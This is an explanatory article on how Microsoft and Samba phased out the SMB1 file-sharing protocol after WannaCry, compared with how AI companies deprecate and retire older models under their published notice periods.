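# Switching off SMB1 by default, and whether it is a precedent for retiring older AI models

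## SMB1, WannaCry and what it means to switch something off by default

Server Message Block (SMB) is a protocol, or set of rules, that lets computers on a network share files and printers. Office computers often use it to open folders on other machines, and copiers often use it to save scans to a shared drive. SMB1, the first version, ran on practically every Windows computer for many years. In October 2017 Microsoft stopped installing it by default in new releases of Windows. The developers of Samba, a free reimplementation of SMB that runs mainly on Linux and similar systems, switched it off by default in September 2019. Software makers rarely withdraw an old and unsafe feature that people still use, and the public record of this withdrawal is unusually full. AI companies face a comparable decision over older models with known weaknesses against misuse.

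### A protocol from the 1980s

Barry Feigenbaum designed SMB at IBM in 1983 so that DOS programs could open files on another computer much as they opened local ones. Microsoft adopted the protocol later in the decade and built it into Windows. It suited small local networks, where the machines usually belonged to one organisation and few people worried about hostile users. Eight months before WannaCry, Ned Pyle, one of the people in charge of SMB at Microsoft, wrote in *Stop using SMB1* (2016) that the protocol was "designed for a world that no longer exists".

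The main thing SMB1 lacked was protection against an intruder who can read or alter the traffic between two machines. SMB2 came with Windows Vista, which went on general sale in January 2007. It strengthened the signatures that computers use to check that nobody has changed a message on the way. It was also simpler, with nineteen commands instead of more than a hundred. SMB3 followed in 2012. Steve French, who works on the Linux kernel's SMB software, explained on the Linux Kernel Mailing List (2017) that SMB3 improved even on late forms of SMB2 because it supports encryption and requires a check called "secure negotiate".

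That check concerns the first step of any SMB connection, in which the two computers agree on a version. Newer releases of Windows kept SMB1 alongside its successors so that they could still talk to older equipment. This made downgrades possible, in which a connection falls back to the weaker version or an attacker forces it to. Pyle warned that an attacker between two machines could do this to any client that still accepted SMB1, unless the shared folder required encryption, and said Microsoft had seen it happen. An old version that nobody uses therefore weakens connections that would otherwise use the new one, for as long as it is left on.

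By 2016 few organisations had a good reason to keep SMB1, and SMB2 could do everything that it did. Pyle listed three legitimate reasons: running Windows XP or Windows Server 2003, using some old management software, and using ageing office printers that scan to a shared folder. "SMB1 brings no special value except ubiquity," he told the news site Bleeping Computer the following year, in remarks reprinted by IBTimes UK.

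### WannaCry

WannaCry was ransomware, software that locks the files on a computer and demands payment to release them. It was also a worm, a program that spreads from one machine to the next by itself, and it spread through a flaw in Microsoft's SMB1 code. The US National Security Agency had found the flaw and built an exploit for it, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017. Microsoft had already released a fix, MS17-010, on 14 March, as it pointed out two days after the outbreak in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017).

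The outbreak began on Friday 12 May. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, and slowed that evening when a security researcher triggered a kill switch in the worm's code.

The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2018) found that the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services for England's National Health Service (NHS). WannaCry locked staff out of devices at 34 of them. The other 46 were not infected but were still disrupted, for instance because they shut down email as a precaution or shared records with an infected trust. The worm also infected 595 GP practices (family doctors' surgeries). NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the full number at about 19,494, based on the normal ratio of follow-up to first appointments. At least 139 patients lost an appointment after an urgent referral for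 possible cancer, and five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients and paid no ransom. At the time of the investigation, the NHS had not calculated the cost of the disruption.

Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, and the March patch would have protected them. About 5% of the NHS's equipment still ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft had stopped issuing patches, and some of that was inside MRI scanners that hospitals could not update themselves. NHS Digital, the service's national IT body, had sent out alerts about the patch on 17 March and 28 April, but it could not compel trusts to act, and the Department of Health had no formal means of finding out which trusts had acted. NHS Digital had also assessed security on site at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. According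 to the National Audit Office, properly managed firewalls would have kept the worm out whether or not a trust had patched.

Windows 7 could also use SMB2. The infected machines had the better protocol already, with the old one still running beside it.

### Four responses to an unsafe feature

Accounts of SMB1 often run together four different measures: patching, deprecating, switching off by default and removing.

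A patch repairs particular flaws and leaves the feature working. MS17-010 fixed the flaw that WannaCry used, and SMB1 otherwise worked as before. Patches can protect machines already in service, provided that someone installs them, but they do little about weaknesses in the design itself, such as SMB1's lack of encryption.

When a company deprecates a feature, it announces that the feature may be removed later, but the feature keeps working in the meantime. In *Features Removed or Deprecated in Windows Server 2012 R2*, a list from 2013, Microsoft included SMB1 among the deprecated features, which it described as "planned for potential removal in subsequent releases". It noted that SMB1's eventual removal would cut Windows XP and Windows Server 2003 off from file shares. Two years later, in *The Deprecation of SMB1*, Microsoft urged administrators to prepare and manufacturers to plan for a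 Windows without it. The post described deprecation as "a warning that it could go away at any time", but also confirmed that Windows 10 would ship with SMB1 still on. One reader replied that removing it completely while people still used Windows XP would be "a huge mistake".

A feature that is off by default ships disabled or uninstalled, and runs only where someone has deliberately turned it on. Samba (2019) did this to SMB1 in version 4.11 by making SMB2 the oldest protocol its programs would accept by default. Anyone who needed SMB1 could turn it back on by changing a setting. Administrators therefore no longer had to know about SMB1 and turn it off, and only the people who depended on it had to do anything.

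The difficulty with a new default is the systems already running when it arrives. A Samba user asked in July 2019 whether older releases would get the change too. Jeremy Allison (2019), in *Turning off SMB1 make slashdot and theregister !*, replied that the developers could not alter the defaults of releases "already out of the door", though users could make the change themselves with one line of configuration. Rob VandenBrink (2019), in *Samba Project tells us "What's New"*, warned security staff that existing installations would need fixing by hand. Microsoft's own plan, as first described, had a similar limit. According to bit-tech's *Microsoft to disable SMBv1 in Windows 10 Redstone 3 update* (2017), Pyle said that the new default would apply to clean installations and leave existing systems unchanged.

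Removal deletes the code, so no setting can bring the feature back. Programs that depend on it stop working until their owners find another method. People at Microsoft used the word more loosely. In June 2017 a company representative told Threatpost that "SMBv1 is being removed", and Pyle wrote that "the full removal has begun", although the change was a new default that users could reverse.

Only some measures against SMB1 would have prevented the NHS infections. Microsoft had deprecated the protocol almost four years earlier, but deprecation alone protected nobody. The trusts could have stopped the infections by installing the patch or by turning SMB1 off on their own machines. Turning it off by default in the next release of Windows 10 would not have protected a hospital running Windows 7.

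### What happened when

The dates do not support the usual account, in which WannaCry prompted the withdrawal of SMB1 and both Microsoft and Samba acted in 2017.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2007 | Windows Vista goes on general sale with SMB2, and keeps SMB1 beside it |
| June 2013 | Microsoft lists SMB1 as deprecated |
| July 2015 | Windows 10 arrives with SMB1 optional but still on |
| September 2016 | Pyle publishes an appeal to stop using SMB1 |
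| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft releases the MS17-010 patch |
| April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers leak the exploit |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry breaks out |
| June 2017 | Microsoft confirms that the autumn release of Windows 10 will leave SMB1 out by default |
| July 2017 | Linux kernel developers move their SMB client's default from SMB1 to SMB3 |
| October 2017 | Microsoft ships that release, the first step in a withdrawal that differed between editions |
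| September 2019 | Samba 4.11 switches SMB1 off by default |

In the June 2017 interview that IBTimes UK quoted, Pyle said of the withdrawal, "It started five years ago," which puts the decision in about 2012. He added that Microsoft had made the decision public in 2014, but Microsoft had published the deprecation list in 2013, and the list is better evidence than an official's recollection. On either date, the decision came years before WannaCry. Threatpost also reported that the plan was years old and was not a reaction to WannaCry or the leaked exploit.

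WannaCry may still have influenced the timing. In 2015 Microsoft had not named the release that would drop SMB1, and Pyle said that the company settled on dates and operating systems only "later". Microsoft publicly confirmed the plan about a month after the outbreak, when few customers would have been inclined to object. It was already testing internal builds without SMB1 by then, which suggests that the engineering was well under way, but it is unclear from Pyle's account whether the outbreak affected the date.

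Samba's change came more than two years after WannaCry. The developers released a preview in July 2019 and the finished version on 17 September, and The Register's *Years late to the SMB1-killing party* teased them for the delay. The mistaken date of 2017 may come from confusion with the Linux kernel, which has its own client for connecting to shared folders. French (2017), in *Improve security, move default dialect to SMB3 from old CIFS*, did give "recent publicity about security vulnerabilities" as the reason for changing that client's default (CIFS is another name for the old dialect).

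Within two months, the kernel's new default met objections. Thorsten Leemhuis (2017), in *RFC*, proposed reversing it because it was confusing users, while granting that this was one of the rare cases in which some breakage was unavoidable. A reply on the Linux Kernel Mailing List disputed the principle behind the change, arguing that a default should be the "most convenient" choice, not the "best and most secure" one. Version 4.13, released that September, still made SMB3 the default and kept SMB1 available to those who asked for it, according to *Linux Kernel 4.13*. The objection to the principle has some force. Most people never change a default, so a strict one breaks things for users who don't know why, though a lax one would leave them unknowingly exposed.

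### The question for AI models

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has the weights can run the model. Some companies publish the weights. Others keep them on their own computers and sell access to the model through an endpoint, an address to which customers' software sends requests. Each request can name a model version, which is one fixed release of the model. Companies often keep older versions running after a new one appears because customers have built products around them. Companies may train some safeguards against misuse into the model, so that it declines certain requests, and place others around it, such as input and output filters or checks on account holders. In the AI industry, a deprecated version still works but is no longer recommended by the company, and usually has a shutdown date, while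 a retired version is no longer available through the company's standard service.

The four responses to SMB1 have rough counterparts for old AI models. A company can improve the filters around an old model, announce that it will be retired, restrict it to customers who ask for it, or shut it down. But SMB1 was plainly less safe than its replacement and offered almost nothing that the replacement lacked. Whether old models are in the same position depends largely on whether they are easier to misuse than newer ones and how much people keep using them after a company withdraws them, especially where others already have the weights.

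## How Windows and Samba withdrew SMB1, step by step

Microsoft took more than five years to switch SMB1 off by default throughout Windows, starting with the October 2017 release and ending with Windows 11 Home in February 2023. Samba's developers changed their default in a single release. Both let users turn SMB1 back on, and Microsoft was only starting to delete the code in late 2026.

### Finding out who still used it

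Before turning SMB1 off, an administrator needs to know which machines depend on it. Microsoft built an audit setting into Windows to log each device that tries to connect to a server over SMB1. Windows 10 and Windows Server 2016 had this setting. According to Microsoft's *How to detect, enable and disable SMBv1, SMBv2, and SMBv3 in Windows*, monthly updates added it to Windows 8.1 and Windows Server 2012 R2 in July 2017, and to Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 R2 in May 2018. Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which got the audit a year after WannaCry.

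Pyle suggested that organisations too small to have a security team record a sample of network traffic and look for SMB1 in it. He also advised administrators to start removing the protocol on a small scale and work up, and said they didn't have to finish in a day.

An audit covers only one organisation's network, but on 1 June 2017 Pyle also started a public list of products that needed SMB1 and asked customers to send in more. Microsoft wanted evidence from the manufacturer, ideally its documentation, though a reply to a customer's support request could be enough, and it did not accept posts on third-party forums (Microsoft, 2017). Redmondmag's *Microsoft Lists Products Using Insecure SMB 1 Protocol* reported that the first version named Canon, Cisco, IBM, NetApp, QNAP, Sonos, Synology and VMware, among others.

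A later version lists 31 companies, including Microsoft itself for Windows XP and other old systems. According to 23 of the entries, the manufacturer did not publicly document its need for SMB1. In most of those cases, a customer had found out by asking the support desk. Pyle told customers that it was up to them to get manufacturers to publish the information, because Microsoft could not force manufacturers to do so. He had already reminded buyers that "you have the wallet" and that competitors were moving to SMB2.

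Some manufacturers seem to have stopped requiring SMB1. QNAP, Synology and Sonos are missing from the later version of the list, and Microsoft had invited companies to write in when their requirements changed. But the list gives no reasons for deletions, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to public pressure.

### One edition at a time

SMB software consists of a server, which lets other machines connect and open folders on this one, and a client, which connects to folders on other machines. An ordinary Windows PC has both.

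A clean installation of Windows 10 version 1709, released in October 2017, left out the SMB1 server in every edition and the client in most, though Home and Pro kept the client. A test version that summer had already dropped the server and kept the client. Windows Report's *Microsoft removes SMB1 from Windows 10 by default following Wannacry attack* explains that a PC running the test version could still connect to other devices over SMB1 but could not accept SMB1 connections from them.

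In Home and Pro, Windows uninstalled the client after 15 days without use, not counting days when the computer was switched off, according to AskWoody's *Win10 1709 and later are supposed to uninstall SMBv1*. Home and Pro computers upgraded from an older version of Windows kept both parts of SMB1 at first, and Windows then uninstalled each part under the same rule.

The 15-day rule went further than the plan Pyle had first described, which would have left existing systems unchanged. It applied automatically to some machines already in service, provided that they took the upgrade. On upgraded business editions, such as Enterprise, Microsoft let administrators decide whether to keep SMB1.

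Windows 10 version 1809 dropped the SMB1 client from clean installations of Pro in late 2018. Windows Server 2019 also stopped installing SMB1 by default. Microsoft's *Features removed or no longer developed in Windows Server* lists SMB1 as a removed feature, but describes it only as "no longer installed by default".

Home was the remaining edition that still installed the SMB1 client. In *SMB1 now disabled by default for Windows 11 Home Insider*, Pyle (2022) announced in April 2022 that preview builds of Windows 11 Home no longer installed it, and later added that the change had shipped in February 2023. The change did not affect upgraded PCs already using SMB1, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Gets Ready to Disable SMB1 Protocol on Windows 11* (2022).

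| Edition | Server part left out of clean installations | Client left out of clean installations | Computers upgraded to version 1709 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise and similar | Version 1709, October 2017 | Version 1709, October 2017 | Kept SMB1 until an administrator removed it |
| Pro | Version 1709, October 2017 | Version 1809, late 2018 | Lost each part after 15 days without use |
| Home | Version 1709, October 2017 | Windows 11, February 2023 | Lost each part after 15 days without use |

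### Why the server part went first

WannaCry spread by connecting to the SMB1 server component on other machines, so leaving that component out of new PCs closed that route. The client's risk was the downgrade that Pyle had warned about in 2016.

Pyle explained that Microsoft kept the client in Home and Pro because many home and business network drives could use only SMB1, and without the client their owners could not have opened their own files. CentrumXP's *SMB1 domyslnie wylaczony w Windows 11* quotes his explanation in Polish. Microsoft accepted some risk of downgrades on Home computers for another five years to keep more of these drives usable. The 15-day rule, where it worked, limited this risk to people who used the client.

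Large organisations lost SMB1 before households did. Despite their complicated networks, they had staff who could run an audit, read the vendor list and reinstall the protocol if something failed. Techzine quotes Pyle as expecting the change to Windows Home to cause "consumer pain". He wrote that the people with very old equipment were "the least likely to understand" why a new laptop could not reach an old networked hard drive.

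Users could still reinstall SMB1 because some equipment had no easy replacement. Pyle's examples were old factory machinery, medical equipment and home network drives. A hospital with a scanner that supported only SMB1 could turn the protocol on only for the machine that needed it, which would be much safer than having it on everywhere.

The same option helped manufacturers that had not updated their products. Trend Micro, a security company, told customers installing one of its older products on Windows 10 to enable SMB1 and disable SMB3 first, but warned them not to leave the newer versions off afterwards. According to the vendor list, Autodesk said that its design program Revit supported SMB2 and SMB3 but recommended that customers disable both and use SMB1. Customers who followed such advice were less safe than before Microsoft changed the default, because they had also turned off the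 better versions of the protocol.

Even with SMB1 disabled, Windows replies when an old device tries to start an SMB1 connection. Microsoft explained that this keeps Windows Explorer from freezing while it waits for an answer. If the device then tries to continue using SMB1, Windows closes the connection and logs the attempt so an administrator can find the device.

### Two mistakes

The 15-day rule failed on some machines in the next release of Windows 10, version 1803. On 20 July 2018 Pyle reported that it did not work on new Pro machines with that version, or on machines upgraded to it directly from a release older than 1709. The rule worked on machines that had run version 1709 before upgrading. BornCity, a German technology blog, reprinted Pyle's notice.

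Users find this kind of fault hard to notice. If Windows removes SMB1 from someone who needs it, a scanner or drive stops working and the owner complains, but if it fails to remove SMB1 from someone who doesn't, everything keeps working and the computer stays exposed. Anyone relying on automatic removal therefore has to check that it happened.

Microsoft also took years to update its own advice. One of its tools for checking Windows server settings included advice to enable SMB1 until 2022, nine years after the company declared the protocol deprecated and nearly five years after it began leaving SMB1 out of new installations.

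### Samba and the Linux kernel

Samba also has a server and a client, and the developers had to prepare the client first. Its tools used SMB1 by default, so they would have failed to connect to a Windows server without SMB1. Samba 4.7, released in September 2017, changed the default to allow newer versions. The Linux kernel's separate client had moved its default from SMB1 to SMB3 that July, which drew the objections already described.

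Samba 4.11, released in September 2019, then raised the minimum SMB version for both the server and the client. By default, old devices could no longer connect to a Samba server, and Samba's client tools and other programs built on its client library could no longer connect to old servers. The release notes described a general setting that restored SMB1 and a way to allow it for a single command, which let someone fetch files from an old drive without weakening every other connection.

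The developers justified the change by pointing to Windows, which either no longer installed SMB1 or removed it after a period without use. (They gave this period as 30 days, but Microsoft's was 15.) They said that they might remove SMB1 "step by step in the following years" and asked anyone with a strong need for it to file a report. They would not accept support for old Linux kernels as a reason.

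Six months later, a user asked about the status of SMB1. Andrew Bartlett, a Samba developer, replied in *About 4.11/4.12 and SMB1 being disabled by default* (2020) that it was "off by default but fully supported". Bartlett added that the team still planned to remove it, partly because keeping it made it harder to build a good SMB2 server. Apart from any security risk, a feature that few people use still takes up developers' time and can get in the way of work on its replacement. Turning the feature off by default doesn't reduce that work, because the developers have to maintain the code for as long as they support it.

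In April 2022, Allison (2022) announced in *SMB1 can now be removed from the server code* that people compiling Samba 4.17 would be able to leave out the SMB1 server. David Mulder of the Linux company SUSE had rearranged the code to make this possible. A server built without SMB1 keeps only a small stub, which answers an old-style connection request from a Windows machine and switches the connection to SMB2. The server ignores any SMB1 settings in an existing configuration file, so administrators can install it without editing the file first.

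The option to build Samba without the SMB1 server was meant mainly for companies that put Samba into their products, such as makers of network drives. They could then ship devices with no setting that let owners turn on the unsafe server. The standard build still included that server, and the client libraries kept SMB1 in both builds so that people could reach old machines.

### What stopped working

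The effect on owners depended on which part of SMB1 their device needed. Network drives and routers needed the SMB1 client on the PC, because the PC connects to them. The vendor list included the Seagate Central network drive and every Belkin and Linksys router that could share a USB disk. Owners could install newer firmware if the manufacturer had made any, turn SMB1 back on, or buy something else. One Thurrott reader said they had bought a Synology drive in 2020 partly because routers shared disks over SMB1.

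Scanners and office copiers often connect to a PC or server to save documents there, so they failed when the server part of SMB1 was removed. The 15-day rule could make the cause hard to find, because scanning might work at first on an upgraded PC and stop weeks later. AskWoody's *Patch lady* warned readers and computer consultants to think of SMB1 if an older scanner suddenly stopped working. Households that scanned something only every couple of months were especially likely to be affected, because Windows removed the protocol after 15 idle days.

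Some copiers needed only a firmware update. Kyocera had models that supported SMB2 after an update and others that still needed SMB1, but it told only customers which were which. Some Konica Minolta copiers on the vendor list were probably still on sale when Pyle added them, so a company could buy a new copier and have to enable SMB1 to use it.

Sonos was on the first version of the list because its speakers relied on SMB1 to play music from a shared folder on a computer or network drive. Sony's hard-disk music players appear on the later version. Losing SMB1 was an inconvenience for most owners, but their equipment otherwise worked well, and most had probably never heard of the protocol.

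Removing SMB1 also caused problems for people whose equipment all supported SMB2. The Network window in Windows, which shows other computers nearby, relied on an old service called Computer Browser. That service could not work without SMB1, so Windows removed the two together. Shared folders then disappeared from the window, though users could still open them by typing the address. When a Samba user reported this in December 2017, Medalha (2017) replied in *Samba share not appearing in Windows version 1709* that browsing was "not of much use nowadays, anyway".

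Pyle took the complaint more seriously. He explained how to start two other Windows services that find computers by a newer method, though devices that did not support it would still not appear. He preferred that administrators set up permanent shortcuts to shared drives and printers so that nobody had to search for them. Microsoft has since deprecated Computer Browser too, beginning with Windows Server 2025.

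Industrial equipment was harder to deal with. The list included Siemens control panels that ran Windows CE, a small version of Windows for embedded devices. Windows CE had no built-in SMB3 support, but another company, Visuality, sold an add-on that provided it. About half of the security cameras made by Axis could not run firmware recent enough to avoid SMB1. The list also included a laboratory testing device, dental software, and security products from Bitdefender and McAfee.

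One of Thurrott's readers argued that such disruption was acceptable because devices that could use only SMB1 probably had other security holes. The reader said owners should replace these devices, or at least isolate them from the rest of the network. This is sound advice for an office with an old copier, but it is less helpful to the owner of a machine built to last twenty years, who has to pay for the manufacturer's failure to update it. The vendor list shows that the disruption was varied, but its total extent is unknown because the list doesn't include how many people used each product.

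### Whether the code has gone

In the April 2022 announcement, Pyle also said that Microsoft would remove SMB1's drivers and program libraries from a future release of Windows and Windows Server. Anyone who still needed the protocol could install a separate package, which Microsoft would not support. BetaNews' *Microsoft is disabling SMB1 for Windows 11 Home users* (2022) reported that more details would follow within months.

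More than three years later, Microsoft was still repairing SMB1. Its September 2025 updates stopped some computers from opening shared folders over the protocol, and it issued fixes for Windows 10 and Windows 11 that same month, according to *Microsoft says Windows September updates break SMBv1 shares*, a thread on the forum of the antivirus company Norton. Current versions of Windows therefore still contained the code, and enough people used it to make a quick fix worthwhile.

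The US Defense Department's security checklists also covered systems where SMB1 might be present. A February 2026 edition, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Windows Server 2025 must not have the Server Message Block (SMB) v1* (2026), required administrators to make sure SMB1 was not installed. The Windows 11 checklist of May 2026, also published by STIG Viewer (2026), still described ways to disable it and warned that some older network drives might support only SMB1.

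In November 2026, Microsoft announced plans to delete SMB1 and eleven other features from Windows Server 2028, whose first preview became available on the 17th. WinFuture's *Windows Server 2028* (2026) reported that the protocol would lose all its drivers and libraries, and that old drives, scanners and copiers would no longer be able to save documents to the server. Microsoft still planned to offer the unsupported package that Pyle had promised. moinmoin's *Windows Server 2028 entfernt einige Funktionen* (2026) described SMB1 as already gone. That was slightly premature, because Microsoft warned that preview builds might still contain some of the listed features and that its plans could change before release. It is unclear when Windows 11 will follow.

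Samba had not announced a removal by then either. Its release notes for version 4.23 list no removed features, nor do the notes it published in August 2026 for the first release candidate of version 4.25. The SMB1 server was probably still in the standard build, switched off, seven years after the developers first said they might remove it.

Even if Microsoft keeps to its plan, SMB1 will remain available on older servers for years. Microsoft (2026) says it does not remove components from a release it still supports, and long-term releases of Windows Server get ten years of support. Windows Server 2025 came out in November 2024, so its owners should be able to turn SMB1 on until 2034.

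## How AI companies retire old models today

A company that runs an AI model on its own machines can stop it for every customer on the same day, whereas a new Windows default reaches a computer only when someone installs the release that contains it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, now retire models several times a year under published rules about how much warning they give. They mostly cite computing capacity, reliability and simplicity as reasons, and seldom safety.

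### States and notice periods

OpenAI classifies each model in its API as active, deprecated or shutdown. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* calls the last state "retired" and adds a fourth, "legacy", for models that no longer get updates and may be deprecated later.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, and at least three months for image generators and specialised variants, such as versions adapted for chat or coding. It may retire models labelled "preview" with much less notice, such as two weeks, and advises customers not to build critical products on them. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for every publicly released model.

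OpenAI added minimum notice periods to *Deprecations* between late 2025 and August 2026. Before that, the notice it gave varied widely. It gave a year's notice for a version of GPT-4 that accepted long inputs, but only three days' notice for four coding models in March 2023. (One of the four later reappeared on the list with a shutdown date in January 2024.) OpenAI has loosened the rule since August, when the three-month category covered only specialised variants. By November it had added image generators to that category, and on 10 November it gave three months' notice for GPT Image 2, compared with about six for its previous image models.

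Anthropic used to give customers much more than its minimum notice, including about six months for Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3. Since December 2025, every retirement date it has announced has fallen 60 to 62 days after the notice. For each active model, it also publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire the model. For Claude Fable 5.2, that date is 9 November 2027.

Google also publishes earliest shutdown dates. *Gemini deprecations* defines a deprecation as the announcement that Google no longer supports a model and will soon shut it down. Gemini 2.0 Flash, released in February 2025, had an earliest shutdown date of February 2026 and a named successor. For business customers, Google Cloud's *Generative AI on Vertex AI deprecations* refers to a minimum period set in the company's terms of service, and one software module got exactly a year. Preview models get less time. At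 the end of September 2026, Tech Dev Notes, a log of changes to Google's documentation, recorded that three preview versions of the Veo 3.1 video generator would shut down on 22 October. Google had listed no date until then, so users had about three weeks' notice.

### Finding the old model and replacing it

Microsoft had to ask administrators to audit their networks for SMB1 and depended on customers to report which products needed it. AI companies can see who uses an old model because every request passes through their systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both email customers who are using a model that is about to be retired. Anthropic also lets customers download a spreadsheet of their usage, broken down by model and by API key, the credential a program uses to identify itself. OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in a format that customers' programs can check automatically.

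A customer who receives a retirement email still has to find where its own systems name the old model. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) warned that website plugins and chatbots set up in 2024 or 2025 might still use one of the retiring models. Many plugins save the model choice in a database, so a search of the website's code would miss it. A small business that paid someone to install a chatbot two years ago may know as little about its model as the owner of an old scanner knew about SMB1.

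Both companies name a replacement for nearly every model they retire, but customers still have to test it. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna in place of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the smaller "mini" version of each. According to Digital Matters, Luna costs less than any of the four for the same amount of text. But by default it reasons before answering, which can slow it down, raise the total bill and break older plugins.

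Developers raised similar problems in *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum about a large batch of retirements announced that April. One pointed to complaints that the newer version of a text-to-speech model did not follow instructions properly, so some people still needed the old one. The announcement also caused confusion because OpenAI's email included a model that was not being retired, and the speech model temporarily disappeared from the published list.

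A model may remain available to some customers after its shutdown date. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to keep using a model by arranging dedicated capacity through the company's sales team. This is the part of OpenAI's rules most similar to SMB1's "off by default", although Windows users could turn SMB1 back on without asking or paying anyone. Cloud companies that resell the models may also keep them longer, on their own schedules.

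### The reasons companies give

Anthropic says that it retires models "to ensure capacity for new model releases". A hosted model needs computers kept ready to run it, and those computers cannot serve its successor at the same time. Samba's developers had a milder version of this problem, since maintaining SMB1 made it harder to build a good SMB2 server. Anthropic also says that retirement forces users who value a particular model to switch, and that researchers lose models they were studying or using for comparison. It adds that retirement poses risks to safety and to the welfare of the models, so safety is a reason for caution about retirement in Anthropic's explanation.

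OpenAI usually says it retires models "to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose the right models". In September 2025 it added that use of the models it was retiring had declined. Its April 2026 announcement, which included the last of the GPT-3.5 and original GPT-4 models, did not mention declining use. One developer replied in *Deprecation notice* that people had depended on these models for years and that the explanation was "simply not a good enough reason". OpenAI's announcements gave no specific reason for many other retirements, including those of GPT-5 and the reasoning model o3.

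Both companies introduce their lists by saying that they retire older models as "safer and more capable" ones arrive. This general claim about the newer models does not imply that a particular old model had become too dangerous to keep, and the companies leave old models running for months after announcing their retirement.

OpenAI has one rule that could apply to a dangerous model. Its minimum notice periods hold "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* also promised customers "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such cases, but by November the company had removed that sentence. The exception lets OpenAI act quickly if, for example, criminals are exploiting a weakness that it cannot otherwise fix. But OpenAI does not define a safety concern or promise to tell the public when it has used the exception. Anthropic's retirement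 rules have no similar exception to its 60 days' notice.

### Three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

The uncertainty about the exception matters for a retirement now under way. On 14 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions from the API on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, but in its rules OpenAI promises six months for generally available models like these.

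| OpenAI model | Announced | Shutdown | Notice | Minimum under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and o3 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months | 6 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, for coding | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 6 months | 3 months |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and mini versions | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months | 6 months |
| GPT-5.5 cyber preview | 5 November 2026 | 1 February 2027 | 88 days | May be as short as 2 weeks |
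| GPT Image 2 | 10 November 2026 | 10 February 2027 | 3 months | 3 months |

OpenAI's announcement gave no reason, as Digital Matters pointed out, and did not mention the safety exception. Close relatives of these models had received the full period. The first version of GPT-4o and the smallest GPT-4.1 model, nano, both shut down on 23 October 2026, six months after OpenAI announced their retirement.

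An outsider therefore cannot tell whether this is a safety or compliance decision, or a departure from the rules for some other reason. The same would be true of any future retirement if OpenAI shortened the notice without explaining why. Microsoft's handling of SMB1 was much easier to follow because the company had said for years that the protocol was unsafe and that customers should stop using it.

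The notice periods apply to the API, and OpenAI can withdraw a model from ChatGPT separately. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, just over two weeks later. It had removed the model once before and restored it after users complained. Developers will keep access through the API for eleven months longer than ChatGPT users. Home users of Windows, by contrast, were the last to lose SMB1, because Microsoft expected them to have the most trouble without it.

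### Sora and a model for cybersecurity

A video generator is a plausible example of a product that an AI company might withdraw because of misuse. OpenAI's Sora app, launched in September 2025, let people insert themselves into short videos. On 24 March 2026, OpenAI said it would close the app and withdraw the Sora 2 models from its API.

OpenAI reportedly closed Sora for commercial reasons. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the company wanted to narrow its focus and free up staff and computing power. Sora used a lot of computing power, and its downloads had fallen 45% by January. The closure also ended a planned deal in which Disney would have licensed more than 200 characters and invested $1 billion. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives dates and instructions for exporting videos, but no reason. The company's list of retirements also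 gives no reason and, unusually, names no replacement.

OpenAI's conduct fits the commercial explanation. TechInformed noted that OpenAI had added longer videos and higher resolution to the Sora API on 12 March, twelve days before it announced the shutdown. A company worried about what customers were doing with the models would probably not have made them more capable that month. The app closed on 26 April, but OpenAI kept the API open until 24 September, six months after the announcement. Concerns about misuse may still have played some part in private, but OpenAI did not use the faster timeline that its rules allow in such cases.

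Misuse would also be a natural worry with the cyber preview model in the table, since the skills that help defend a computer system can also help someone attack it. Because the model was a preview, OpenAI could have withdrawn it at about two weeks' notice without invoking any exception, but it gave almost three months. OpenAI suggests replacing it with "the most capable cyber model available to you", which implies that different customers have access to different models. OpenAI seems to be managing the risk of misuse mainly by controlling who may use each model, and it gave no safety reason for retiring the old one.

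### The end of self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI is also withdrawing fine-tuning, a feature that lets customers train an existing model further on their own examples so that it adopts a certain style or handles a specialised task better. The staged withdrawal resembles that of SMB1 more closely than most model retirements do. In August 2024 OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT‑4o to developers on every paid plan and said that a few dozen examples could be enough for strong results (*Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*, 2024). To guard against misuse, it continuously ran automated safety tests on the fine-tuned models and monitored how customers used them.

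On 7 May 2026 OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it stopped existing customers from training new models if they had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027 no customer will be able to start new training. Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI shuts down their base models.

The July rule works much like the Windows rule that uninstalled SMB1 after 15 days without use. Both took a feature away from people who were not using it and gave active users more time. OpenAI allowed a longer idle period and withdrew less, since customers who lost access to training could still run their existing fine-tuned models. But Windows users could reinstall SMB1, whereas OpenAI's timeline gives organisations no way to regain access to training.

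OpenAI had previously closed products to new users before retiring them. In June 2024 it gave a year's notice that it would retire the long-input version of GPT-4, and eleven days later it limited the model to existing users. This resembles Microsoft's original plan for SMB1, which would have changed new installations and left existing ones alone. Closing a product to new users stops the number of dependent customers from growing while existing ones prepare to leave.

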